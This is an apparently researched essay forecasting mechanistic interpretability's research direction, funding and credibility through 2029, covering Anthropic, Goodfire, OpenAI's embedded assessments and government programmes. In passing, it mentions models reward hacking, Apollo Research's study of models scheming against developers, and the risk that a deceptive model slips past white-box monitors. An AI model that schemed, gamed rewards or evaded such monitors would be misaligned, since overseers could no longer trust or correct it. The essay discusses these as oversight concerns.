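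Researchers will therefore probably first automate work that a computer can score, such as finding planted flaws or predicting when a neuron will activate. Finding planted flaws is a pragmatic aim, but predicting activations could contribute to a complete account. Oxford AIGI's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes a test for explanations. If a model gives a doctor a wrong prediction, a good explanation should help the doctor notice the error. This test is closer to the pragmatic aim, because researchers could measure whether the explanation helps without knowing how the rest of the model works.

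tsogt is more hopeful about trust, arguing in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because different models come to represent the world in similar ways. If so, developers could use a model they already trust to examine one they don't, which would ease the problem Olah raised in 2023 about relying on AI to check AI. But the argument is weakest when the stronger model is much more capable, which is also when it matters most, because that model may have concepts the weaker one lacks.

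### Those who still want the whole explanation

Some paid researchers still support the ambitious agenda. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI has defended it, the Alignment Research Center recruits for a theoretical version of it, and Goodfire has endorsed the claim that networks are readable as they stand. Goodfire labelled four of the six projects it dated between October 2025 and January 2026 as fundamental research, although having customers might be expected to push it towards applied work. The two applied projects were the detector of personal information for Rakuten and a search for signs of Alzheimer's disease.

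Six projects are a small sample, and a "fundamental" project need not aim at a complete account. One of the four, for instance, studied how models memorise text, which might also interest someone who isn't seeking complete understanding. But the list shows that a company selling interpretability can keep doing basic research, at least while its investors are patient. The ambitious core is more likely to survive as a specialism with a few committed employers than to disappear or regain its old position.

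### Forecasts for 2027 and 2029

These forecasts are inferences from the evidence above, and the probabilities are rough judgements. Each date means 31 December of that year.

| Forecast | 2027 | 2029 | Indicator | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs take a smaller share of the workshop's accepted papers than in 2026, and by 2029 less than half that share | 75% | 60% | "Sparse autoencoder" or "SAE" in the title or abstract, at the latest edition | A share at or above the 2026 level in 2027, or at least half of it in 2029 |
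| At least two organisations with paid researchers still pursue complete or nearly complete understanding | 90% | 70% | A stated goal, and a publication towards it in the previous 12 months | Fewer than two that meet both conditions |
| Neither Google DeepMind's nor Anthropic's team has made complete understanding its main goal again | 96% | 88% | The teams' own statements of priorities | One such statement from either team |
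| AI agents have described at least 95 per cent of the neurons in an open model with 30 billion parameters or more | 60% | 85% | A public catalogue that scores its descriptions on unfamiliar text | No such catalogue, or one without scores |

The SAE forecast uses SAEs' share of papers because the total number of papers is growing so fast. If SAEs fell from 30 to 15 per cent of papers while the workshop tripled in size, the number of SAE papers would still rise by 50 per cent. Nobody has published the 2026 share, but accepted papers are public, so anyone could calculate it. The forecast would fail if university groups kept adopting SAEs faster than other methods spread, which is quite possible given the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues.

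Three organisations now appear to meet the conditions of the second forecast, so it could still hold if one dropped out. The figure for 2029 is lower because the ambitious part of a field has often shrunk while its applied part survived.

The third and fourth forecasts are in tension. A tested catalogue of nearly every neuron would remove one reason for giving up on complete understanding, and a team with thousands of capable agents might then try again. This is the main reason for allowing a 12 per cent chance of a return to that goal by 2029. The chance isn't higher because a catalogue of parts would leave their interactions unexplained, and because both teams will probably have more urgent uses for the agents.

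## What to expect of funding

AI companies, venture capital firms, philanthropists and governments fund interpretability, but they want different things from it and could withdraw at very different speeds. Shallow Review estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse engineering. If each cost an assumed $500,000 a year in salary and computing, the work cost $50 million to $100 million a year. That is tiny by the standards of the AI industry, so decisions by a few funders can change it a great deal.

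### AI companies' own teams

AI companies mostly pay for help with their own problems, such as deciding whether to release a model or explaining an incident. They can also stop funding the work faster than any other funder, because an executive can move researchers to another team within weeks. Outsiders may not notice until publications stop appearing.

Anthropic has enough cash to fund its interpretability team, but computing power is scarcer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. A team of 100 people costing $1 million each per year would use less than a thousandth of that remainder annually. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, expects the company to need more, and describes its core business plan as using AI to build better AI. Interpretability researchers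 want some of the same chips, so a cut to their resources might begin with less computing power for each researcher. That would slow their work without changing the size of the team.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. New shareholders might press for cuts to research that earns nothing, but they would have little power to force them. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the board. Dario Amodei, who made the public case for interpretability in 2025, is one of the seven. The founders could still change their minds and cut the interpretability team's funding.

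### Goodfire's investors

Goodfire is the clearest case of venture capital funding interpretability. In April 2025 the company announced a $50 million round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the other investors. On 5 February 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) covered the next round, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. Google DeepMind's team had announced its retreat from complete reverse-engineering two months earlier. This evidently did not deter the investors, although some may have agreed to terms before they read about it.

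*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's announcement of its second funding round, describes a platform with two main uses. Customers can reshape and monitor their models, or extract scientific knowledge from models that outperform human experts at a narrow task. Goodfire's examples are a language model that it trained to make half as many false statements and a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. The company also promises to continue basic research because it expects breakthroughs to lead to better tools. Investors in the round were not paying for a complete account of a model. To them, the basic research is a bet on future products, and Goodfire could cut it without losing customers.

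If venture investors lost interest in Goodfire now and refused to invest more, its researchers might not be affected for a year or more, because investors cannot take back money they have already paid. If Goodfire spent a hypothetical $75 million a year, the $150 million it raised would last until early 2028.

Goodfire's backers are also less independent than they appear. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners took part in both rounds, and both have also invested in Anthropic. Having several funders seemed to protect other fields, but this overlap weakens that protection for interpretability.

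Goodfire's value has since become harder to judge. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer of 2026, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. They considered paying more than four times the February valuation. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable outside OpenAI. Because no sale took place, the price is evidence of one buyer's interest rather than of Goodfire's market value.

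The Information also reports that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work. Cammarata makes the most ambitious claims of anyone at Goodfire, so ambitious claims still seem to attract money, even if the buyer needs practical help.

### Goodfire's researchers inside OpenAI

The two companies settled on a more modest arrangement. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups would work inside OpenAI to examine its models and safeguards. The groups are Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models scheme against their developers) and Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

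OpenAI says, in a description quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the models' internals. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work progresses.

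Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems right, since the main reader of the results is the company whose models Goodfire is studying. The other arrangements put more weight on informing the public. Apollo Research, for example, has promised two public reports and can say how any redactions affect its conclusions. A contractor is less independent but may have steadier funding, because a company has more reason to renew a service that its engineers use every day.

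The companion arrangements are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, or two person-years. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Altman had offered outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the programme appears much more restrictive. A pilot can become permanent, but OpenAI can also let one lapse without having to announce a cancellation.

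### Philanthropy

Philanthropists can pay for work that has no customer. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and planned to spend about $40 million over five months. Its 21 research areas included toy models for interpretability, ways to find features, and monitors that read activations, so the call covered both ambitious and pragmatic research.

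Grants usually run for a year or more, so philanthropic funding tends to decline slowly. But a field that relies on one large foundation could lose much of its funding if that foundation changes strategy, and much of Open Philanthropy's money has come from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

New funding may come from the AI companies themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts Amodei's list of costly things Anthropic has done for safety, including a recent contribution of 5 per cent in stock to a public benefit fund. If some of that reached interpretability, ambitious researchers could gain a funder with no product to sell. However, because the contribution is in stock, a slump in AI would reduce its value just as the companies were looking for savings.

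### Governments

The United States government named interpretability as a priority in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan recommended a programme led by DARPA, with the National Science Foundation and the government's AI standards centre, to advance interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack. The government argued that when nobody can explain a model's answers, the model is hard to predict, and so hard to trust in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The government therefore wants reliable behaviour, which a pragmatic programme could deliver.

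The plan came with no money. Agencies have to find it in budgets that Congress approves, so government funding is slow to start, but a programme usually runs for several years once it begins.

In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million whose research areas include interpretability. Anthropic was one of the partners, so even this public programme drew partly on the AI industry.

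Governments can also create demand without paying for it. OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfil commitments it made under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. A commitment of this kind might do more for monitoring than a small grant programme, because the company has to keep paying. It would do little for research on a complete account, because no such assessment needs one.

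### Why growth is hard to interpret

Interpretability has more funding than it had in early 2025, when its leading teams still had the larger goal. We can't conclude from this that cutting the goal did no harm, or that it helped, because two other things happened at the same time.

Funding for AI of every kind grew enormously, and some of it would have reached interpretability whatever the researchers promised. The AI break-ins of summer 2026 then left the industry eager for better oversight, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Goodfire saw an opportunity, and its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) begins with the attack on Hugging Face before introducing the company's monitors for models that cheat.

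Looking at interpretability's share of AI safety funding instead of its total removes part of the problem. Suppose that interpretability funding doubles from $100 million to $200 million while all AI safety funding triples from $500 million to $1.5 billion (these figures are invented). Interpretability's share would fall from 20 per cent to about 13 per cent despite the growth in its funding, so fundraisers and critics would each have a figure to quote.

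METR and Apollo Research are another useful comparison because they mostly study what models do and write, while Goodfire studies their internals. All three benefit from the boom and from the demand that incidents create. If Goodfire's income grows much faster than theirs over the next two years, buyers probably want white-box methods in particular. If all three grow at about the same rate, buyers want oversight and care less about the method. OpenAI chose all three on the same day, which fits the second explanation slightly better, but a single customer is weak evidence.

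Neither comparison can isolate the effect of the smaller goal, because we don't know what funders would have paid if the two teams had kept promising complete understanding and the same incidents had happened. I suspect the companies would have paid about as much, since they needed investigators urgently, and that philanthropists would have been a little more willing to fund ambitious work.

### The autumn fall in AI shares

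The boom has already faltered. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had lowered its target by $10 billion because some investors were cutting their commitments during an AI sell-off. The main index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

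OpenAI signed up the four assessors two weeks after the report about its funding round, which is mildly reassuring. A company raising $20 billion can easily afford a few dozen outside researchers, and one that a state is suing over its agents' behaviour has good reason to keep them. Interpretability research is cheap enough to survive a moderate slump at the large companies.

In a deeper slump, a low budget would be less likely to protect an interpretability team, because companies that are laying off staff usually look at what each team contributes. A team whose monitors run in production could show this more easily than one trying to explain every circuit in a model. Start-ups are more exposed. Goodfire does not have tens of billions in reserve, and if it needed to raise money in a bad market, it might have to accept a lower valuation or sell itself to a larger company. A sale could keep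 its researchers employed but would leave the field with one fewer independent employer.

### Has money moved before the total has fallen?

The third of the earlier predictions was that money would move between groups and methods before the field's total funding fell. This looks right so far, since both leading teams changed their methods while new money was arriving. OpenAI has also brought in an outside interpretability company, although it has its own researchers.

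The evidence is stronger for methods than for groups. Goodfire's $200 million from the two rounds was mostly new money, and nobody had to lose a grant for Goodfire to receive it. The prediction was also easier to meet than it looked when it was made, because a boom would have kept total funding up whether or not the sociologists are right that institutions move slowly. The probability that the prediction holds to the end of 2028 rises from 70 to 90 per cent, but its success would add little support for their account. To test that account, total funding would have to fall, and someone would then have to check which groups lost their money first.

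### Forecasts to 2028

These are inferences from the evidence above, and the probabilities are rough judgements. Staff numbers stand in for total spending, which most companies do not publish.

| Forecast | Probability | Deadline | Indicator | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total: interpretability staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Goodfire do not shrink by more than a fifth in either 2027 or 2028 | 80% | 31 December 2028 | Team pages and author lists, counted every December | A larger fall in either year |
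| Ambitious share: fewer than a quarter of those staff are working towards a complete or nearly complete account of a model | 75% | 31 December 2028 | The four organisations' papers from 2028, sorted by stated aim and weighted by number of authors | A quarter or more |
| Goodfire raises money, or sells itself, at a value of at least $1.25 billion | 75% | 31 December 2027 | Company announcements or reports in established news outlets | No deal, or only deals at a lower value |
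| A government opens a new research call of at least $20 million that names interpretability | 65% | 31 December 2028 | The text of the call, which must date from 2027 or 2028 | No such call |

In an estimated 33 to 50 per cent of the historical cases, the main funder made a sharp cut within two years. The estimated chance of a large fall in mechanistic interpretability funding is lower, at 20 per cent, because no single organisation pays for most of the field and because the summer's incidents are recent. The close connections between funders keep the estimate from being lower still.

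The second forecast is about funding, not progress. If AI agents make ambitious research cheaper, that research could produce more results even as its share of staff falls. The forecast could be wrong if Goodfire grows quickly and assigns most of its new staff to basic research.

OpenAI was willing to consider a price for Goodfire four times what the third forecast requires, so the forecast could still come true at a much lower price. The danger is that a company with money in the bank may wait out a bad market and make no deal by the end of 2027, even if nothing is wrong with the company. The government forecast is below the historical 83 per cent because it allows two years instead of ten and sets a minimum sum.

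The first and third forecasts would probably fail together, because a severe slump in AI would cut both the large companies' budgets and Goodfire's valuation in the same year. Multiplying their separate chances of failure would therefore understate the chance that both fail.

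## What to expect of credibility

A funder can pay for interpretability without believing everything its researchers have promised, so steady funding is poor evidence of trust. People can also trust the researchers without trusting their methods. Someone might still believe Neel Nanda after giving up on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), for example. A company with a respected team and useful tools might still have a weak safety plan. Good research exists on what happens to scientists who admit mistakes, but there is much less on what happens to their methods and hardly any on company safety plans, which matter most to the public.

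### What admitting a mistake costs a scientist

In *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) asked 4,786 American adults to rate an imaginary Researcher X, who had published an interesting result. They then rated X again after each of eight possible sequels. The table shows the effect sizes for four of these sequels. An effect size compares the change in the average rating with how much ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

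| What happened next | X's ability | X's ethics | Truth of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another researcher confirmed the result | +0.27 | +0.28 | +0.57 |
| X failed to repeat the result and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 | Fell |
| X failed to repeat the result and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 | Fell |
| X moved on to other questions without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.24 |

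Publishing the failure helped X's reputation for ability as much as being proved right did, and helped X's reputation for ethics more. Moving on hurt X's reputation most. A smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, but judged X less harshly for moving on.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported that SAEs had performed worse than ordinary probes, which was close to publishing its own failure. The survey suggests that this helped the team's reputation. But the people surveyed were judging a scientist they knew nothing else about, and they had lost nothing by believing the scientist's result. A student who spent three years on SAEs because of the team's earlier enthusiasm may judge the team less generously. Candour may not help a career much either. The researchers in the survey thought that a scientist with exciting but uncertain results was more likely to get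 and keep a job than one with boring but certain results.

Scientists also seem to fear admitting mistakes more than they need to. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to repeat a finding. On a five-point scale, the scientists rated the damage to reputation at an average of 2.87 if the finding was their own, but 2.24 if it was someone else's. They also rated the damage lower for another scientist who admitted the error (2.09) than for one who stood by the result (2.38). Most favoured repeating experiments, so they may have been unusually forgiving. If interpretability researchers share this exaggerated fear, some will have dropped ambitious goals without announcing it, and the public record will understate how many have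 changed course.

Citations show what scientists do, which may differ from what they tell a survey. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) studied authors who had retracted, or formally withdrawn, a single paper. It compared 45,039 of their earlier papers with other papers that had similar citation records. If the authors had not reported the error themselves, their earlier papers lost 6.9 per cent of their yearly citations on average, and 12.5 per cent after five years or more. If they had reported it, the study detected no loss.

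Researchers who reported their own errors may simply have made more innocent mistakes, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. A retraction is also far more serious than a disappointing method. Nobody has withdrawn the main SAE papers, and their results still stand. Both differences suggest the two interpretability teams will lose little credibility.

Junior researchers may lose more credibility than senior ones. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* summarises a 2019 follow-up by the same researchers on how blame for a retraction falls on co-authors. The most eminent tenth of co-authors lost hardly any citations to their other work, while the rest lost significantly more. Readers know Nanda and Olah for many things, but a new researcher may have published only on SAEs.

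### Ranges and vague warnings

A team can also protect its credibility by stating its uncertainty before anything goes wrong. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested two ways of doing so in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Across four experiments, 4,249 people read short texts about subjects such as unemployment or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a range, and others read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

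The range reduced trust in the number only slightly (an effect size of 0.15) and made no detectable difference to trust in its source. The vague sentence reduced trust more, with effect sizes of 0.55 for the number and 0.21 for the source. In a further test, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent to the headline figure of 3.9 did not measurably reduce their trust in the figure or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result among 10,519 people in 12 countries who read about Covid-19. A smaller British study found this also held for predictions of future deaths.

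An interpretability team might therefore lose less trust by writing that an audit finds 40 to 60 per cent of planted flaws than by warning that its tools "may miss some problems". Anthropic's roadmap mostly uses phrases such as "moderate confidence". But the experiments concerned official statistics, whose producers have no product to sell. Readers should also trust an audit less if it misses about half of the flaws, however well the team reports that result.

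### Does the blame stay with the method?

The fourth earlier prediction was that most of the blame for disappointing results would fall on a method rather than on the whole field. Retractions offer some support for this. Lu and colleagues found that reporting the error protected a withdrawn paper's authors, but the paper itself lost over 80 per cent of its yearly citations whether or not they had reported it.

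Some damage to credibility does spread to related work. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) followed 60,000 biomedical papers closely related to about 1,100 retracted ones. The related papers lost about 6 per cent of their citations compared with similar papers elsewhere. Fewer new papers appeared in the affected fields, and American government funding for them fell even more sharply. The damage was greater in fashionable, crowded fields, and interpretability is one. But it was much smaller after honest mistakes than after fraud, and scientists in industry reacted much less than academics did. Since no one has accused the SAE researchers of fraud and many people in the field work for companies, the spread should be small.

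SAEs may not even lose as much credibility as a retracted paper. *Self-correction in science*, a 2022 study of retractions, notes that failed replications seem to have little or no effect on citations. The disappointment over SAEs is more like a failed replication than a retraction, since SAEs work, but not as well as people hoped. That may be another reason university researchers still use them.

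So far, some researchers have blamed the method and others the goal. Cammarata blames the method, which he sees as a detour from studying networks directly. Shone and Dunlap likewise keep the aim of detecting and controlling harmful behaviour but use the model's own neurons instead of trained tools. Nanda mostly blames the goal. He told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that the effort to explain models fully "doesn't really feel like it's going anywhere", but said researchers could do many useful things without it.

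The prediction did not account for this possibility, so it is only partly right about who or what gets the blame. It is doing better on its formal test, which it would fail only if two major laboratories or funders closed their programmes and blamed the whole approach. None is known to have done so. The estimated chance that it passes through 2028 rises from 75 to 90 per cent.

### A breakthrough award six weeks after the retreat

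The best-known press attention to mechanistic interpretability appears to closely fit the certainty trough, in which committed users doubt a technology less than its makers do. Nanda and colleagues announced their change of course on 1 December 2025. According to a press release from MIT Technology Review (2026), the magazine included mechanistic interpretability in its yearly list of ten breakthrough technologies, published on 12 January 2026. This timing could give the impression that journalists were celebrating the technology just as its makers lost faith.

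The dates are correct to within a day. The page for Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* is also dated 1 December but describes the posts as having gone out "yesterday". However, the six-week gap mostly reflects how long a magazine takes to produce. In MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), the pages with the interpretability entry carry production stamps of 2 December, one day after the announcement. The press release describes months of reporting, so the editors had almost certainly chosen interpretability before they could have read the post.

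They also knew about the doubts. The entry described the field as "split on how far you can go with these techniques". A longer article in the same issue quoted Nanda's view that the attempt to explain models fully had not "gone super well", and reported his complaint that Anthropic was learning about simplified copies of its models rather than the models it sells. Part of the award was for reading a model's written reasoning, a black-box method that the entry described alongside mechanistic interpretability.

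Journalists are a poor test of the trough in any case, because they see finished results, as users do, but don't depend on the tools. The award is better evidence of what attracts the press. The entry's examples were discoveries, such as a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In July 2026 the magazine covered Anthropic's discovery of a hidden workspace in Claude, and in October it covered Cammarata's claims. Readers who follow the field through such stories will hear about new findings more often than about methods that researchers have quietly stopped using.

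### Did the makers doubt first?

The fifth prediction was that the makers of interpretability tools would voice serious doubts in public before safety reviewers, policy staff and regulators did. Nanda fits this prediction. When Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, he already hoped for only partial understanding. The interview's introduction suggests that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people "muddle through" if they also use other methods.

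Not all makers are doubtful. Cammarata helped build the field and has become more hopeful about it. The MIT Technology Review article that reported Nanda's doubts also described Anthropic as "gung-ho" about its progress, so two groups of makers disagreed at the same time. Makers may differ as much from each other as they do from users.

The test, which compares the dates of the first published doubts on each side, is also too easy. Makers now often publish a method's weaknesses on the day they release it, as Anthropic did with its written descriptions of activations and OpenAI's team did with its sparse models. Users can hardly publish doubts before then. This raises the chance that the prediction passes from 65 to 85 per cent, but a pass would reflect publishing habits more than the trough. A fairer test would count only doubts that appear after people have started to rely on a tool.

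### What company safety plans rely on now

A safety plan can depend on interpretability in two ways. Interpretability may be essential, as in Grosse's 2024 sketch of a safety case, where the argument fails if the tools fail. Or it may be one of several checks, though losing it can still matter a good deal. If three independent checks each miss a fifth of dangerous plans, 0.8 per cent of those plans get past all three. If one check turns out to be worthless, 4 per cent get past the other two, five times as many.

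In its current documents, Anthropic treats interpretability as an additional check. Its system cards still include evidence from inside the models, but its roadmap no longer has an interpretability goal. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire is mainly meant to help its own researchers make improvements. Neither approach makes a release depend on fully understanding the model.

Companies now put more weight on other kinds of evidence, such as attack testing, in which people or AI systems try to break a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company had only moderate confidence that it could build its automated system for finding jailbreaks by January 2027, but finished nearly three months early. Attack testing provides good evidence about safeguards against misuse, but much less about whether the model itself is hiding something.

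Another kind is inspection by outsiders. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. None of those three figures measures how well anyone understands a model.

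The evaluators could make Anthropic's claims about its own conduct more believable, because outsiders have had to take most of them on trust. But they answer a different question from the one interpretability was meant to settle. For example, an evaluator could confirm that a monitor had checked every conversation and still not know whether a deceptive model would have triggered the monitor.

If written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide, as Lindsey fears, companies may have to rely more on white-box monitors, whether or not the monitors are ready. Safety plans that use these tools could then become less trustworthy even as the tools improve.

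### Safety claims as marketing

Some critics think companies' safety research doubles as advertising. Casper, for example, suspected "safety washing" in 2024. A company that seems to understand its models looks like a safer supplier, and Amodei openly hoped interpretability would give Anthropic a commercial advantage. Anthropic's public research page describes techniques that "allow us to understand models’ inner workings in plain language" and make unsafe behaviour easier to detect, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. The two statements are compatible, but a customer who read only the research page would probably trust the tools too much.

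Defenders can reply that a company interested only in advertising would not announce that its best-known research goal had proved too difficult. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both made such an announcement, and Google DeepMind had also published its negative results. This is a good reason to reject the idea that the research is only for show.

The teams' public retreats are a weaker reason to trust what the companies say in general. If admitting a mistake improves a scientist's reputation, as Ebersole and colleagues found, then it is less of a sacrifice than it appears and weaker evidence of sincerity. The teams also announced their retreats on a specialist forum and a research site, where few customers or politicians would see them. The same qualifications in sales material and statements to governments would be stronger evidence. Kaplan's 2023 statement to the US Senate left out several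 qualifications that Anthropic had published earlier that year.

Trust in a company's plan also depends on how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic looks great to anyone who thinks its approaches can solve the problem, but that things look "rather grim for everyone" if the problem is well beyond them. The failure to reach complete understanding is some evidence that it is. So a reader could fully believe Lindsey's update and become less confident in Anthropic's overall plan.

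### Forecasts to 2028

These forecasts are inferences from the evidence above, and the probabilities are rough judgements. All three run to 31 December 2028.

| Forecast | Probability | Indicator | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers: the eight authors of Google DeepMind's December 2025 post keep their standing | 80% | Citations in 2028 to their earlier papers on subjects other than SAEs, compared with interpretability papers by other people that had similar citation records up to 2025 | A shortfall of more than 10 per cent |
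| Method: a company or outside investigator reports that a white-box check missed serious misbehaviour by a model in real use | 40% | Incident reports and system cards that name the check | No such report |
| Safety plans: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all avoid making interpretability essential to a published argument for releasing a model | 75% | Safety cases, risk reports and system cards | One argument that, by the company's own account, would fail without evidence from the model's internals |

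The first forecast uses Lu and colleagues' method. The main risk is that eight people have written a limited number of papers, so a few very popular ones could distort the comparison by chance.

An incident that the monitor missed could harm the method's credibility more than any benchmark result, because the public would remember that a company had looked inside the model and found nothing. This harm would be more likely if companies always disclosed such failures. The damage would depend on what the company had claimed beforehand. If it had published the monitor's miss rate, people could see the incident as a failure it had told them to expect.

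The third forecast is most likely to fail if models stop writing down useful reasoning. A company might then have no better evidence than its white-box monitors, and it would face commercial pressure to treat them as good enough.
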